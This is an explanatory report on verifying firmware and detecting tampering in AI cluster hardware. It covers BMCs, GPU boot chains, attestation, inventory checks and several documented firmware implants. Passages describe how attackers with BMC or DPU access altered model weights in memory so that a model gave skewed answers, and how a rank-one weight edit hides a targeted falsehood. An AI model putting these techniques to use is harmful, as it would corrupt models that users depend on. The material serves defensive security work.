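# Verifying Firmware and Detecting Unauthorised Changes in AI Data Centre Hardware

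## What firmware runs in an AI cluster, and what does it mean to verify it?

Firmware is software, stored in a hardware device's own permanent memory, that starts the device and controls it at the lowest level. An AI cluster is a group of linked servers on which companies train and run large models. Each server contains several graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic, along with network cards, switches, drives, power supplies and a small second computer that manages the server. Almost all of these parts run their own firmware, mostly hidden from the server's operating system. Verifying firmware means collecting evidence of what code a device holds or has started, and comparing that evidence with a record of what should be there.

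*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimated that a single system may contain tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware. The final 2018 version covers how to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect those that happen anyway, and recover from them.

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 kinds of component that carry a firmware version in a server with eight GPUs, 15 on the motherboard side and six on the tray that holds the GPUs. The server has more than 21 separate copies of firmware, because one entry can cover eight GPUs and each power supply has three version numbers.

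### From power-on to a running job

The baseboard management controller (BMC) starts first. It is a small separate computer on the server board that administrators use to monitor, restart and update the server remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and, as NSA (2023) noted, keeps working when the server is shut down. Dell's support article *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* reports that while the server is off, the BMC is already running but does not yet list the GPU board's firmware, so an update started then can fail.

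The BMC can change the host's start-up settings, install firmware updates and control how the server boots, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The NSA says an attacker who controls a BMC could also turn off other security features and alter data on attached drives. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* points out that antivirus and monitoring software on the host run above this layer and may detect little of what happens there.

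Small controllers surround the BMC. The B300 list has four entries for CPLDs, which are programmable logic chips that typically handle tasks such as switching on power in the right order. Other parts depend on the signals these chips control, though the chips process no model data. The list also has three entries for external roots of trust (ERoTs), small security chips that check or report on the firmware of a neighbouring component. For the earlier DGX H100, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* tells operators to cut mains power completely to activate new CPLD or ERoT firmware, whereas new BMC firmware needs only a BMC reset. Until the restart, a device can still be running the old version after the new one has been stored.

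When a server starts, its main processors run the host firmware. The modern standard is UEFI, though many people still use the older name BIOS, and NVIDIA lists it as SBIOS. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides the startup process into phases. The firmware initialises the basic hardware, then storage, graphics and networking, then picks a disk partition to start from. A bootloader on that partition launches the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the host firmware runs before the operating system and chooses what to load, a malicious version could undermine all the software loaded after it.

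The processors reach the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in devices, and chips on that connection run firmware too. The B300 contains two PCIe switches with their own firmware versions. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* also lists retimers, chips that clean up the PCIe signal.

A GPU board stores start-up firmware called the VBIOS, but the chip also has several small processors that run their own code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how these processors start on an H100. A security processor starts first. NVIDIA's driver, running in the host operating system, then places more firmware in ordinary system memory and passes its location to the security processor. The security processor copies the first piece and checks its signature. That piece then loads and checks a larger one, which manages the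 GPU from then on. Part of a GPU's firmware therefore comes with the driver, so the VBIOS version number does not identify everything the GPU is running. NVIDIA keeps most of this code closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer some of the processors' roles from patents and intercepted driver traffic. They found that NVIDIA's talk and patents were inconsistent about which processor handles attestation.

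These processors sit next to valuable data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the high-bandwidth memory of AI chips as where a job keeps its state, including the model's weights and the gradients that training uses to adjust them.

GPUs working on one model exchange data constantly. In the B300, they do so through NVSwitch chips on the GPU tray, which also has its own management controller (the HMC) and a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA). In NVIDIA's larger GB200 racks, the NVSwitch chips are in separate switch trays. Each switch tray is itself a computer, and NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* shows that it contains a BMC, a host processor with UEFI firmware, an FPGA and the switch chips. NVIDIA's firmware list for the rack also includes the power shelf.

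Traffic to other servers leaves through a network interface card (NIC) or a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processors and operating system. The B300 list includes a NIC, the ConnectX-8, and a DPU, the BlueField-3. A NIC can observe the data sent through it, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that it can also encrypt that data and serve as a security boundary, as Amazon's Nitro cards do when they isolate customers' virtual machines from one another. The cable from the card leads to a network switch, such as a Spectrum-4 running the Cumulus Linux operating system. The switch carries traffic for many servers and can read any data the endpoints have not encrypted.

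Only now can the operating system finish loading its drivers and accept a job.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and roots of trust

Every check on this firmware uses the same few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-384, the function used in NVIDIA's switch trays, produces 384 bits, written as 96 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result, and finding another file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2^384 attempts. A hash therefore identifies a file precisely, but it does not show who made the file, because anyone can compute a hash.

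A digital signature lets others check that firmware came from its manufacturer. The manufacturer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. It computes the hash of the firmware, *h = H(firmware)*, and signs *h* with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the hash, but cannot use that key to make a new signature.

The BlueField DPU shows how the tools fit together. Its firmware, the signature and the public key sit in storage outside the main chip, where an attacker might be able to change them. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the chip itself contains start-up code in read-only memory (ROM) and a hash of the correct public key in fuses that the manufacturer sets permanently, and nobody can rewrite either. At power-on, the ROM code hashes the stored public key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. It then uses the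 key to check the next piece of code, which checks the piece after that, and so on.

If an attacker alters the firmware, its signature is no longer valid. If the attacker also signs the altered firmware with a new key and replaces the stored public key, the signature is valid, but the new key's hash does not match the one stored in the fuses, so the device will not run the firmware. To get past these checks, the attacker would need the manufacturer's private key, a change to the silicon, or a bug in the verification code.

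Nothing on the device checks the ROM and the fuses. They are the device's root of trust, meaning the hardware or unchangeable code that every later check relies on to behave correctly.

Fuses help a chip check its own firmware, but they don't help a remote operator identify which public key belongs to a genuine device. For that, the operator needs a certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to an identity. Certificates form chains in which each is signed with the key that the next one up certifies, ending at a root certificate that the operator already trusts. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates that starts from a secret key NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture and ends at NVIDIA's root. The checking software discards the root certificate supplied by the driver and uses its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false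 root that makes a false chain look valid. The operator still has to trust what the manufacturer says about its own keys. For its ERoT chips, NVIDIA (2026) supports only its own attestation certificates.

### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot prevents unapproved code from running. The BlueField sequence is one form of it, and UEFI Secure Boot is the version on the host. According to the NSA, UEFI Secure Boot first checks code against a deny list of certificates and hashes, then against an allow list, and blocks code that matches neither.

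Start-up checks do not always cover every component. According to NSA, a host in a fast start-up mode may skip the check for components that it uses often or that have not changed. NVIDIA's *Security* page for the older DGX A100 says that the system validates firmware signatures at every update and every boot, except that it does not check power supplies and support controllers at boot. An attacker who found a way to write directly to the memory of those parts, bypassing the update process, would not face a signature check at start-up.

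Secure boot also gives an outsider little to inspect. It acts locally and, according to the NSA, has no mechanism of its own to prove its state to an external party.

Measured boot fills that gap by keeping a record, and it blocks nothing. Before each piece of code starts, the piece before it computes a hash, called a measurement, and stores it somewhere the new code cannot alter. On a server's main board that place is usually the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software cannot simply overwrite one of the TPM's registers. It can only extend it, which means that the chip hashes the old value together with the new measurement:

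*new value = H(old value, measurement)*

Malicious code that starts late can add to the record but cannot remove the entry that describes it. The first code to run is the weak point because no earlier code measures it.

Attestation lets another party check the record. The device signs its measurements with a key that only it holds and sends out the signed report. Many data centre devices do this through a standard called SPDM.

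A server can have any of the three without the others. NSA warns that some administrators mistake TPM attestation for a sign that Secure Boot is on. The TPM can record Secure Boot's settings, but an attestation service may not check them. A server with measured boot alone will still start altered firmware. It will measure that firmware accurately, but the operator will learn of the change only if somebody compares the measurement with the expected one.

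### Who checks whom

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for this comparison. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) defines three main roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In an AI cluster, the attester might be a GPU, the verifier a service that the operator runs, and the relying party the scheduler that decides whether a server may receive jobs.

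The verifier also relies on an endorser and a reference value provider. The endorser vouches, typically through certificates, that the device can measure and sign faithfully, and the reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. NVIDIA fills both roles for its networking products, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The verifier's owner sets the rules for judging the evidence. A manufacturer can publish the correct hash for every version it has released, but the owner still has to decide which versions to accept.

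Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for a relying party to get the verifier's result. In the passport model, the device gets the result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

A server or switch tray contains many attesters. In NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, the BMC collects signed measurements from the security chips beside the other components, and an outside verifier can fetch them all from the BMC. Each chip signs with its own key, so a compromised BMC could withhold a report but could not forge one without that key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre hardware designs, begins its procedure by determining which devices are present. A verifier that does not know a device exists will not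 notice that its report is missing.

### Four questions

An operator who calls a server's firmware "verified" may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that the device is genuine, that the firmware is the manufacturer's, that it is the version the operator approved, or that it has no flaws an attacker could exploit.

The usual evidence that a device is genuine is a signature from a key whose certificate chain leads back to the manufacturer. This establishes the device's identity, but its firmware may still have been altered. A NIST practice guide (2022) shows how buyers can also check the internal components of laptops and servers against information the vendor stored in each machine, which helps reveal parts swapped in transit.

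A signature on the firmware shows that it came from the manufacturer. Supermicro, a server maker, says that its BMC checks the signature on BMC, BIOS and CPLD updates before installing them. The BMC also checks a rollback number, because an old version with known vulnerabilities still has a valid signature.

Only the operator can say which firmware version is approved. The manufacturer's advice is a starting point, but it doesn't always give a single version. NVIDIA's July 2026 guide for the DGX H100 lists four for the TPM. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X release list pairs the ConnectX-8 card with firmware 40.48.1132 in the June 2026 package for B300 servers, and with 40.48.1136 in the newest package for GB300 systems. The same card with the same firmware can therefore be approved in one machine but not in another.

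No signature or measurement can show that firmware is free of exploitable flaws. NVIDIA's offensive security team examined a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) without access to the source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for nine. One of the flaws let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in, and the package lacked several defences standard in modern software.

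A server that carried this package before the fixes came out could pass checks on identity, origin and version, yet an attacker who could reach its management port might still be able to take it over. The board would be genuine, with certificates that lead to the right root. The firmware would be exactly what the vendor released, and its measurement would match the hash the operator listed after testing and approving that version.

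The attestation report would have been the same before and after the team found the flaws. AMI has since patched them, but the patch doesn't update the verifier. A server with the vulnerable firmware will keep passing attestation until the operator installs the new version and removes the old hash from the approved list.

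## What could altered firmware do, and has it happened?

Attackers have installed altered firmware on working servers, routers and firewalls. No public report confirms malicious firmware on a data-centre GPU. Researchers have shown in a laboratory that an attacker with access to a server's hardware can change an AI model's answers, but they did this by altering the copy of the model in memory, not stored firmware.

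An attacker who controls a server's operating system can steal a model or stop a training job without altering firmware. Altering it mainly helps the attacker keep access, because the changes stay in the device's own storage when an administrator wipes the disks and reinstalls everything. If a cloud company rents the same machine to one customer after another, firmware altered by the first could still be there when the second starts using it.

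### Shown in a laboratory

Eclypsium, a US company that sells firmware security tools, published the most direct study of AI servers on 29 October 2026. The company's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a joint demonstration with NVIDIA. The team attacked an NVIDIA computing platform and altered a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output.

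*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two results. In one, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. The two examples show that an attacker can steer a model's answers, but not how reliably the change would hold when users phrase their questions differently.

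The researchers started from inside the data centre. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker must first gain access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain protections must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

Devices on the PCIe connection can read and write a server's memory without involving its main processors. Network cards depend on this direct memory access for speed. The usual safeguard is the IOMMU, a unit in the processor that confines each device to the memory the operating system has assigned to it. If an operator leaves the IOMMU off or sets it too loosely, a compromised data processing unit (DPU) can reach memory that has nothing to do with network traffic.

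According to 何, NVIDIA's spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium replies that such controls work only as well as operators configure them. Both positions can be true, and how much the attack matters in practice depends on how many data centres run with the protections off, which a demonstration on a prepared machine can't establish.

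The team's attack came in through the DPU or BMC, but it changed the answers by writing to memory. Access to the DPU was enough for that, so an attacker with a stolen administrator password might never need to modify the DPU's signed firmware. A check of that firmware would then give the same result before and after the attack.

Ordinary security tools would probably miss it as well. Eclypsium describes the compromise as outside the view of traditional security controls, and a write from the DPU involves no host program for them to watch. Hashing the model file before loading it doesn't help either. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a privileged component can change the model "after the normal verification steps have completed", so the file on disk still matches its hash even though the copy in memory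 has changed.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It advertises firmware monitoring for AI data centres, backed by a database of 15 million known-good firmware images (*Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, 2026), and it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). However, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible, according to Kalaycı. NVIDIA's part in the work also adds some credibility, since a manufacturer has little to gain from exaggerating an attack on its own platform. But NVIDIA does sell security products, and it announced a new one for AI agents at about the same time.

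Host software alone can produce a similar result. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, ran a test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. No firmware was involved. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a technique that academic researchers developed to change a single fact in a language model. It alters one weight matrix *W* in one layer:

*W′ = W + uvᵀ*

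Here *u* and *v* are vectors, and *uvᵀ* is the matrix formed by multiplying each entry of *u* by each entry of *v*. For an input *k*, the layer's output changes from *Wk* to *Wk + u(v·k)*. The attacker chooses *v* so that *v·k* is large for inputs about the target subject and close to zero for most others. The model then gives a false answer on that subject and behaves almost normally elsewhere, so a routine test of its general ability could easily miss the edit.

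Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a tool to detect this kind of tampering. The tool links each program launched on the GPU to the Python code that launched it. That could expose a malicious module on the host, but a write from a DPU has no Python code to link to. Attackers may also have other routes to GPU memory, such as the bit-flip attack that The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes on a workstation card.

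In 2019 Eclypsium tested whether a firmware change would survive IBM's cleaning process between cloud customers. It rented a physical server from IBM, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC firmware and added a BMC user account. It then returned the server and rented the same one again. IBM's process had removed the account, but the altered firmware was still there. Eclypsium called the problem Cloudborne, and IBM responded by reinstalling BMC firmware between customers. The experiment did not involve a malicious implant, but it showed that a firmware change could pass from one customer to the next in a commercial cloud.

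### Exploited in the field

The best evidence that attackers target the management controllers (BMCs) of modern servers is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software. (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities.) The flaw lets an attacker bypass the BMC's login check and take full control of it, and received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, shortly after AMI released a fix.

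Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in several products, including the HPE Cray XD670, a server that holds eight NVIDIA GPUs for AI work. It warned that an attacker could use the BMC to install malware, tamper with firmware, force the server into endless restarts or permanently damage its components. It searched Shodan, an index of devices reachable from the internet, and found more than 1,000 potentially exposed machines. That count excludes controllers on private management networks, where most operators put them. An attacker who has already broken in could still reach those controllers.

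On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw to be listed there. CISA adds an entry only when it has reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw in an attack, and it gave US civilian agencies three weeks to fix this one. It did not name the attackers or their victims, or describe what the attackers did with the access. The entry therefore confirms break-ins through the BMC, but not changes to its firmware.

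Vulnerabilities of this kind keep appearing. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to AMI's software, on behalf of the security company runZero. The flaws affect how OpenBMC handles IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers remotely. Some let an attacker bypass the login, while others give a user more rights than the administrator granted. The disclosure is evidence that controllers are exposed, and it shows that the problem extends beyond one supplier's code. Researchers have also found ways around the signature checks that some BMCs apply to updates. These would let an intruder with temporary access install a permanent implant.

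Altered firmware has turned up on real devices several times. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz published an analysis of iLOBleed, an implant it had found in the firmware of iLO, HPE's server management controller. The implant repeatedly erased the disks of the servers it infected. It also blocked firmware updates, which left the malicious firmware in place, but showed administrators a success message and the new version number.

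The disguise was detectable because infected controllers showed the old iLO login page beside a newer version number, and HPE had redesigned that page in newer versions. Amnpardaz confirmed the tampering by analysing the firmware. A version number reported by a device is weak evidence of what firmware it is running, because that firmware supplies the number. The older HPE servers in this case also lacked a hardware root of trust that could have blocked the altered code at start-up.

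BlackTech, a hacking group that the US and Japanese governments link to China, obtained administrator access to Cisco routers and replaced their firmware with a modified version that contained a hidden login. The NSA, the FBI, CISA and two Japanese agencies described the attacks in a joint advisory in September 2023. The group favoured small routers in a company's branch offices, from which it could move into the headquarters' network over connections the company already trusted.

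BlackTech got the modified firmware past the router's checks by first installing an older version that Cisco had signed, a technique known as a rollback attack. The agencies did not publicly explain how they discovered the altered routers. They advised operators to look for unexplained restarts and version changes, and to check the firmware in both storage and memory against Cisco's known-good hashes. Cisco responded that it had no sign of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its products, and that secure boot prevents its modern devices from running modified firmware.

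In 2025, investigators found altered start-up code on Cisco firewalls. Government agencies asked Cisco in May to help with a series of break-ins involving its ASA 5500-X models. Cisco reported in September that the attackers had used previously unknown flaws, turned off logging, intercepted administrators' commands and crashed devices to hinder analysis. On some firewalls they had also modified ROMMON, the low-level code that starts the device, so that their malware survived restarts and software upgrades. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre analysed the start-up implant and named it RayInitiator.

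The investigation began with signs of intrusion, not with a failed firmware check. Cisco's engineers then extracted firmware from infected devices and, by analysing it, found one of the flaws the attackers had used. Cisco saw the altered ROMMON only on models that lacked its Secure Boot and Trust Anchor technologies, which anchor start-up checks in hardware. On the day Cisco published, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to find their ASA firewalls and copy the devices' memory for examination.

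In all three cases, the attackers succeeded on equipment without a modern hardware root of trust. This is good evidence that such protection makes this kind of implant harder to install, but weaker evidence that newer equipment is free of implants, because an attacker able to defeat the stronger checks would also be harder to catch. None of the cases involved a server known to be training or running AI models, though AI clusters contain the same kinds of device.

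### Argued to be possible

The most serious claims about AI clusters involve combinations of these techniques that nobody has publicly reported from the field. Eclypsium's *Securing supply chains for GenAI models and hardware* argues that an attacker could exploit BMC flaws remotely to place a lasting backdoor in NVIDIA's DGX servers, and use it to control the models, the training data and the results. Each step has some support. Attackers have broken into BMCs, iLOBleed persisted in BMC firmware, and the 2026 demonstration altered a model from a device beside the host. But to quietly change a model through a lasting implant in an AI server, an attacker would need to make all these steps work together on current hardware with its protections on.

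Eclypsium's 2026 report also covers models that write software. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the report's suggestion that a small change could make a model more likely to write weaker certificate checks or include an unsafe software component. Every program that included the code would be affected, and the damage could remain after the compromised server was gone. This is a plausible extension of the demonstration, since the same access to the weights would be enough, but an attacker would have to make the edit specific enough to escape the developers' tests and reviews.

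Malicious firmware on a data-centre GPU belongs in this group too. The lack of a public case has at least two possible explanations. One is that an attacker would need a signing key or a flaw in the GPU's signature checks. Another is that most of the firmware is closed, so few people outside NVIDIA could recognise an altered copy. The absence of reports is therefore only modest evidence that no such implant exists.

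Attackers may also have little reason to alter GPU firmware. Geller describes the host machine, with its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Someone who controls the host can rewrite a model in GPU memory with ordinary software, as Stojaczyk and Tinoco did. GPU firmware would mainly attract an attacker who expected the operator to find the intrusion and rebuild the host, and who wanted to keep access afterwards.

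## How do operators find out what hardware and firmware they have?

Operators collect most of their inventory from the machines. A program in the server's operating system can list the parts it detects, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) can supply another list, partly by querying the devices inside the server. This information is usually unsigned, so a compromised component can return false data. To find a missing or substituted part, the operator also needs records from outside the machine that show what the manufacturer built and what the operator bought.

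### Three ways to collect the list

In-band tools run on the host. On Linux, *lspci* lists the devices connected over PCIe, and *dmidecode* prints tables of system information that the host firmware prepares at start-up. NVIDIA's *nvidia-smi* uses the GPU driver to report each GPU's serial number and VBIOS version. All of this information passes through the operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system can change any of it without touching the hardware. In-band tools are still useful because they show drivers and other host software that a BMC may not track.

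Redfish is a standard web interface for managing servers, published by the industry group DMTF. The BMC normally provides it over a separate management network. Redfish's firmware inventory returns an entry for each component. An entry can describe, for example, the BIOS, BMC firmware, firmware for other devices or system drivers, according to *SoftwareInventory 1.12.0*, the hosting company Selectel's reference page for the format.

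The number of entries is therefore not the number of parts. In an example from NVIDIA, a single BlueField DPU has 11 entries, including ones for its UEFI firmware, operating system and network drivers.

A Redfish list can also leave things out. Lenovo's *Resource FirmwareInventory* defines an entry as one component managed by that Redfish service, so a part the service doesn't manage has no entry. Lenovo's SMM3 management module lists the primary and backup firmware separately but hides items the platform does not support, which can include power-supply firmware. A missing entry may mean that the part is absent or only that the BMC cannot report on it.

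Because the BMC generates the Redfish response, an attacker who controls the BMC can falsify it. An encrypted connection protects the response only after it leaves the BMC, so encryption would not have exposed iLOBleed's false version number.

For many devices, the BMC gets its information through the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM), a set of standard messages between a BMC and the parts around it. DMTF's *Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) for Firmware Update Specification* (2023) defines two queries that every participating device must answer. The first returns identifiers for the device type, such as PCI vendor and device numbers. The second returns the version of each firmware component on the device.

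That second reply lists the active version separately from any pending version waiting for a restart. It also shows what kind of restart the new version needs and whether the device's settings allow a return to older firmware. A device may also report a pending update installed through the host's operating system, which helps the BMC detect a change it did not make.

The device's own firmware writes the reply, and the format has no field for a signature, so malicious firmware can falsify the reply. DMTF also lets one device reply for others attached to it, as a storage controller might for its disk drives. A compromised controller could then falsify the drives' replies as well as its own. Support for this is optional, so the BMC may not detect some attached devices.

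Operators can compare the hardware list from the host's in-band tool with the one from the BMC. If the host detects eight GPUs and the BMC reports seven, the operator should investigate. Operators learn less from a match, because the in-band tool and the BMC may both get their data from the same device firmware. To rule that out, they need a signed report from a part of the device that the suspect firmware does not control.

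### What to record

A useful inventory has one record for each part. The record lists the part's model, serial number and, if it has one, its certificate or a hash of the certificate. It also lists the part's rack, server and slot, so that a technician can find the part and the operator can notice if it moves.

The inventory needs a separate line for each firmware slot, a place where the device stores a copy of its firmware. A device may run version 2 while holding version 1 as a backup and version 3 as a pending update. If the inventory lists only version 2, the operator won't know that the device could revert to version 1, and any flaws in it, after a failed start.

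Security settings belong in the record too, such as whether secure boot is on and whether the device accepts older firmware. Each reading needs a time and a source. If the operator later discovers that an attacker controlled a host in March, it can discard the readings that in-band tools took there that month and keep those from other sources.

### Bills of materials and platform certificates

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the programs and libraries in a piece of software or firmware, with their versions. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a product's physical parts and often their suppliers. An SBOM is most useful when researchers find a flaw in a component that several manufacturers share, such as AMI's BMC software. The operator can search its SBOMs for that component instead of waiting for each server maker to announce that its products contain it.

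Eclypsium advertises a product that generates these lists automatically for AI servers, including a separate one for firmware. If somebody replaced a part in transit, a list made by scanning the delivered machine will include the new part as though it were original. To notice the replacement, the operator needs a list that the manufacturer made before shipping.

Operators can use platform certificates to find out what components a machine contains. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets the standard for the TPM security chip, defines these certificates as signed files that each list the components of one machine. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) prints parts of a certificate that HP Inc. issued for a demonstration HP machine. The certificate identifies the machine by its TPM, made by Infineon, and lists components by type,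 manufacturer and model. Such certificates can also include serial numbers.

Linking the certificate to the TPM prevents a simple fraud. If a dishonest seller copied a valid certificate from a good machine to a bad one, the check would fail because the bad machine has a different TPM.

### From the factory to daily use

NIST's practice guide SP 1800-34, by Boyens and colleagues, describes a prototype that follows a computer from manufacture through delivery to use. They built it with Dell, HP, Intel, Seagate and other companies, and tried it on laptops, ordinary servers and hard drives, but not on GPUs.

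The manufacturer records a machine's parts at the factory and signs the record. After a Dell server is assembled, its BMC, which Dell calls iDRAC, creates a hardware-protected private key. Dell signs a certificate that covers the matching public key and the list of components, and the certificate ships inside the iDRAC. Intel instead keeps its files on a web portal, where the buyer looks them up by the machine's serial number.

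The guide recommends keeping a newly delivered machine on a quarantine network until it passes verification. The administrator gets the certificate, checks that its signature leads back to the manufacturer, scans the machine and compares the parts with the signed list. If everything matches, they add the machine to the organisation's asset database.

For the servers and some of the laptops, the team ran the scan from a clean operating system loaded over the network, so malware on the delivered disk could not alter the results. Malicious host firmware still could, because it supplies some of the information the scan reads. The prototype matched its database records using an identifier from the host firmware. Any operating system can read this identifier, but it doesn't prove the machine's identity.

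Before comparing any parts, Dell's tool challenges the iDRAC to prove that it holds the private key from the factory, and stops if the proof fails. Otherwise, it produces a log of the parts that left the factory and the parts now present.

Software repeats the comparison once the machine is in use, so a new memory module makes the next check fail even if the repair was legitimate. The owner can fix this with a delta certificate, a signed description of the change that links to the manufacturer's original certificate. For Dell servers, the company's technicians make a new component list, which Dell then signs. An operator with thousands of servers has to update these records promptly after every repair, or its staff will get used to ignoring failed checks.

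The guide gives limited evidence that the method catches swapped parts. The team gave Intel's tool the component file of a different machine, then repeated the test with the wrong platform certificate. In another test, they changed the hardware settings of a virtual machine. The system detected every mismatch. These tests show that the comparison works when the reported parts differ from the list, but none involved an attacker who had copied the expected details onto a false part. Boyens and colleagues say that their evaluation was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker.

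According to SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management*, the NSA encourages US government bodies that run national security systems to buy computers with suitable security features and to use TPMs and platform certificates to test them before acceptance.

### Why a serial number is not enough

In most of NIST's checks, the manufacturer signs the expected serial number, but the number the part reports is unsigned. A memory module, for example, stores its serial number in a small chip that the scanning tool reads. A counterfeiter can copy the number from a genuine module into a fake, which then matches the platform certificate.

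The Seagate drives in the same project had better protection. Each drive held a private key and a certificate signed by Seagate that included the drive's serial number. The checking tool confirmed that the certificate led back to Seagate's root. It then sent the drive a new challenge and used the public key in the certificate to check the drive's signed reply.

A counterfeiter could copy a genuine drive's serial number and its certificate, which isn't secret. But the fake could not sign the new challenge without the private key. If the thief had instead substituted another genuine Seagate drive, it would sign correctly, but the serial number in its certificate would not match the one on the purchase record.

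The signature identifies the chip that holds the key but gives little information about the rest of the board. If someone replaced another component on a network card, the card would still sign with the same key. Many simpler parts, such as cables and most memory modules, have no key, so for those the operator has to rely on serial numbers, physical inspection and trust in the supplier.

### A worked example

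Suppose an operator buys one DGX B300, which should have eight GPUs and two PCIe switches according to NVIDIA's firmware guide. Suppose also that the purchase record lists two BlueField-3 cards and eight data drives, with a serial number for each, and that the supplier has provided a hash of each card's certificate.

The operator reads the inventory through Redfish, then starts the server from a clean operating system and runs in-band tools. The table shows part of the result.

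| Part | Expected | Source of expected count | Reported | Serial numbers | Signed identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8 | NVIDIA's guide | 8 | Recorded for the first time | Valid |
| PCIe switch | 2 | NVIDIA's guide | 2 | Not checked | Not checked |
| BlueField-3 card | 2 | Purchase record | 2 | Both match | One does not match |
| Data drive | 8 | Purchase record | 7 | Seven match | Not checked |

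The BMC lists only seven of the eight drives. The in-band tools also find seven, which makes a BMC reporting error less likely. Both methods would miss a dead drive, so a technician checks the bay and finds it empty.

The substituted card is harder to find because the count, models and serial numbers are all correct. The operator discovers it only by sending both cards a challenge to sign. Both return valid signatures with certificates that lead back to NVIDIA, but the hash of one certificate doesn't match the purchase record. That card is a genuine BlueField-3, but apparently not the one the supplier shipped.

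Somebody may have swapped the card and copied the old serial number onto the new one, or the supplier may have sent the wrong hash. The operator should keep the server out of service until it knows which, because a swapped card could contain altered firmware or settings. If the card had failed to produce a valid signature, it might have been counterfeit or faulty.

This result depended on the supplier's certificate hashes. If the purchase record had listed only serial numbers, the operator could still have caught a counterfeit that lacked a valid key, but would have caught the genuine substitute only if NVIDIA's certificate contained the serial number, as Seagate's did.

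A full inventory would be much longer. It would cover all 21 kinds of component in NVIDIA's guide, and the two BlueField cards alone would add 22 lines if each had 11 entries, as in NVIDIA's example. The operator would also save every GPU's certificate at this first reading, to compare with in later checks. The saved certificates cannot reveal a swap that happened before delivery.

### What Section 1513 requires

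US law does not yet explicitly require AI companies to do any of this. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, covers AI systems that the Department of Defense acquires. It directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for those systems, then to change the department's procurement rules so that contractors must follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The rules would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

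The framework must cover tampering, continuous monitoring and supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". The section never mentions hardware, firmware or bills of materials. It defines the covered technology as an AI system and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it, but its examples are source code, model weights, algorithms, data and evaluation software. The reference to counterfeit parts suggests that Congress also had physical equipment in mind. How much of a server's hardware and firmware the rules cover will depend on the framework.

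Section 1513 contains no provenance requirement, although Eclypsium's brochure for the department presents automatic bills of materials as a way to meet the section's "supply chain provenance requirements". But a contractor might well use a bill of materials to show that it manages the risk of counterfeit parts.

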